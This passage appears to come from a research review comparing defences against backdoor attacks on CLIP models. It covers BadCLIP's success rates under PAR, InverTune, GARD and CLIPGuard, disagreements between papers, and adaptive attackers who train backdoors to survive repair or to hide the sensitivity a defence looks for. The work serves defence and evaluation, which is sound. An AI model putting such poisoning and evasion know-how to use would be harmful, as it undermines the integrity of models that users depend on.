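The defender needs enough clean pictures. The ASR of BadCLIP was 14.62% with 1,000 clean pictures and 3.75% with 5,000. The pictures need not include the target, since removing every mushroom picture did no harm, but they must be free of poison. One poisoned picture added to the 20,000 raised the remaining ASR to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%. Verma and colleagues had found CleanCLIP similarly fragile with five poisoned pairs in 100,000, the same rate as one in 20,000. A defender could at least check 20,000 pictures by hand.

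### The same defence in different papers

Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested PAR and InverTune against BadCLIP with "mushroom" as the target. Their results for the remaining ASR differ widely:

| Defence | Sun and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Sun and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | Wang and colleagues, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 17.78% | 2.50% | 76.37% | 19.59% |
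| InverTune | 0.49% | 6.06% | 0.17% | 4.70% |

The largest disagreement is over PAR on ViT-B/32, at almost 57 percentage points. The backdoors may explain it, because each team planted its own, and two models with an ASR near 99% can differ a great deal in how hard they are to clean. The defence's settings may not be the reason, since Wang and colleagues say they took PAR's learning rates from the InverTune paper. A stronger repair in one paper doesn't explain the gap either, because PAR lowered accuracy more in Sun and colleagues' test and still removed less of the backdoor.

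InverTune did best in the paper that proposed it, but the GARD paper reports that GARD beat it. Both papers found that InverTune left BadCLIP with an ASR of about 6% or less and that CleanCLIP failed on ViT-B/32, and these shared findings are more reliable than any single figure.

The amount of clean data also changes the ranking. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 ImageNet pictures, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 99.86% after PAR, 99.92% after CleanCLIP and 4.19% after InverTune. The smaller set also allowed only about 3,100 updates, compared with about 78,000 for 500,000 pairs, so PAR and CleanCLIP might have done better with more epochs or a higher learning rate.

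ASR also depends on the task. After PAR, Wang and colleagues' ViT-B/32 model had an ASR of 19.59% in classification but 99.34% in retrieving captions for images. Sun and colleagues count a caption-retrieval attack as successful if a caption about the target appears anywhere in the top ten. If Wang and colleagues used the same rule, a repair that moved the target from first place to fifth would count as a success in classification but a failure in caption retrieval.

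### When the defender cannot change the weights

A customer who sends pictures to somebody else's model can't fine-tune it, but can alter the pictures first. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, propose a method called CLIPGuard that needs only the embeddings the model returns:

1. Divide the picture into a grid, hide one cell at a time, and measure how far the embedding moves.
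2. Run a segmentation model on the most sensitive cells to outline candidate regions.
3. Remove each region in turn and measure both the change in the embedding and the drop in similarity to the model's top answers.
4. Paint over the regions with the highest scores, using an image generator or a simpler method that fills them in from the surrounding pixels.

The method relies on a small trigger having an outsized influence on the embedding, but a picture's real subject also has a large influence. Hiding the dog in a photograph of a dog moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to "dog", so the method risks painting over the object the user wants to classify.

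On STL-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.23% to 3.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.60% to 81.67%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 98.80% to 2.13% and clean accuracy from 58.60% to 55.34%. The attack had poisoned 10% of the training pictures, far more than in the other tests. With an 8-by-8 grid, the defence took 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the larger pictures, and it has to run every time the model is used.

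Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report that Adversarial Backdoor Defense left BadCLIP with an ASR of 27.23% on STL-10 and 49.56% on the ImageNet subset, with accuracy losses of about 15 and 6 points. However, some of the rows in their comparisons may not come from new tests on the same models. The ASRs for CleanerCLIP and PAR against BadCLIP are identical on both datasets, at 19.87% and 30.40%. For CleanerCLIP against the Blended attack, the accuracy of 52.61% and the ASR of 12.84% match those Xun and colleagues published for a different encoder on all of ImageNet. A clean accuracy of 58.60% is also surprisingly low for ten easily distinguished classes, and close to what CLIP with a ResNet-50 achieves on 1,000 classes. The figures for CLIPGuard itself therefore need independent confirmation.

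It is also unclear why the method works on triggers that cover the whole image. The published ASR for the Blended attack is about 6% on both datasets, even though painting over a few regions should leave most of the overlay in place.

### What each defence takes for granted

| Defence | Main premise | Clean data in the tests | Known or likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanerCLIP | changing the meaning of captions breaks the link to the trigger | 500,000 pairs | vision transformers |
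| Adversarial Backdoor Defense | adversarial perturbations resemble the trigger | clean data for fine-tuning | perturbations that lie far from the real trigger |
| PAR | clean pairs restore ordinary associations but not the false one | 250,000 to 500,000 pairs, real or synthetic | small clean sets |
| InverTune | a perturbation reveals the target | 50,000 pictures | a wrong guess at the target |
| EftCLIP | a second model disagrees with CLIP about triggered pictures | 100,000 to 250,000 pairs, plus triggered pictures | no triggered pictures to examine |
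| GARD | untriggered pictures have correct embeddings, and a search finds the sensitive directions | 20,000 pictures | one or two poisoned pictures in the clean set |
| CLIPGuard | the trigger occupies a small, influential region | none, but thresholds set for each dataset | the picture's real subject |

All of these defences except CLIPGuard require the model's weights. None requires the defender to know the trigger in advance, though EftCLIP comes close because it needs triggered pictures.

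An attacker who knows the defence can try to violate the assumption it relies on. The main experiments on CleanerCLIP, InverTune, EftCLIP and CLIPGuard include no such attacker. Wang and colleagues did test two strategies against GARD: training the backdoor to survive the repair, and trying to hide the sensitivity GARD looks for. They applied each strategy to two kinds of backdoor on ViT-B/32, and the ASR was at least 97.01% before the repair and at most 0.76% after it. The result is more impressive because these attackers controlled the training as well as the data, but the defence's own designers chose both strategies. The first strategy also approximated the repair by simulating only two steps at a time, so an attacker with more computing power could attempt a closer simulation.
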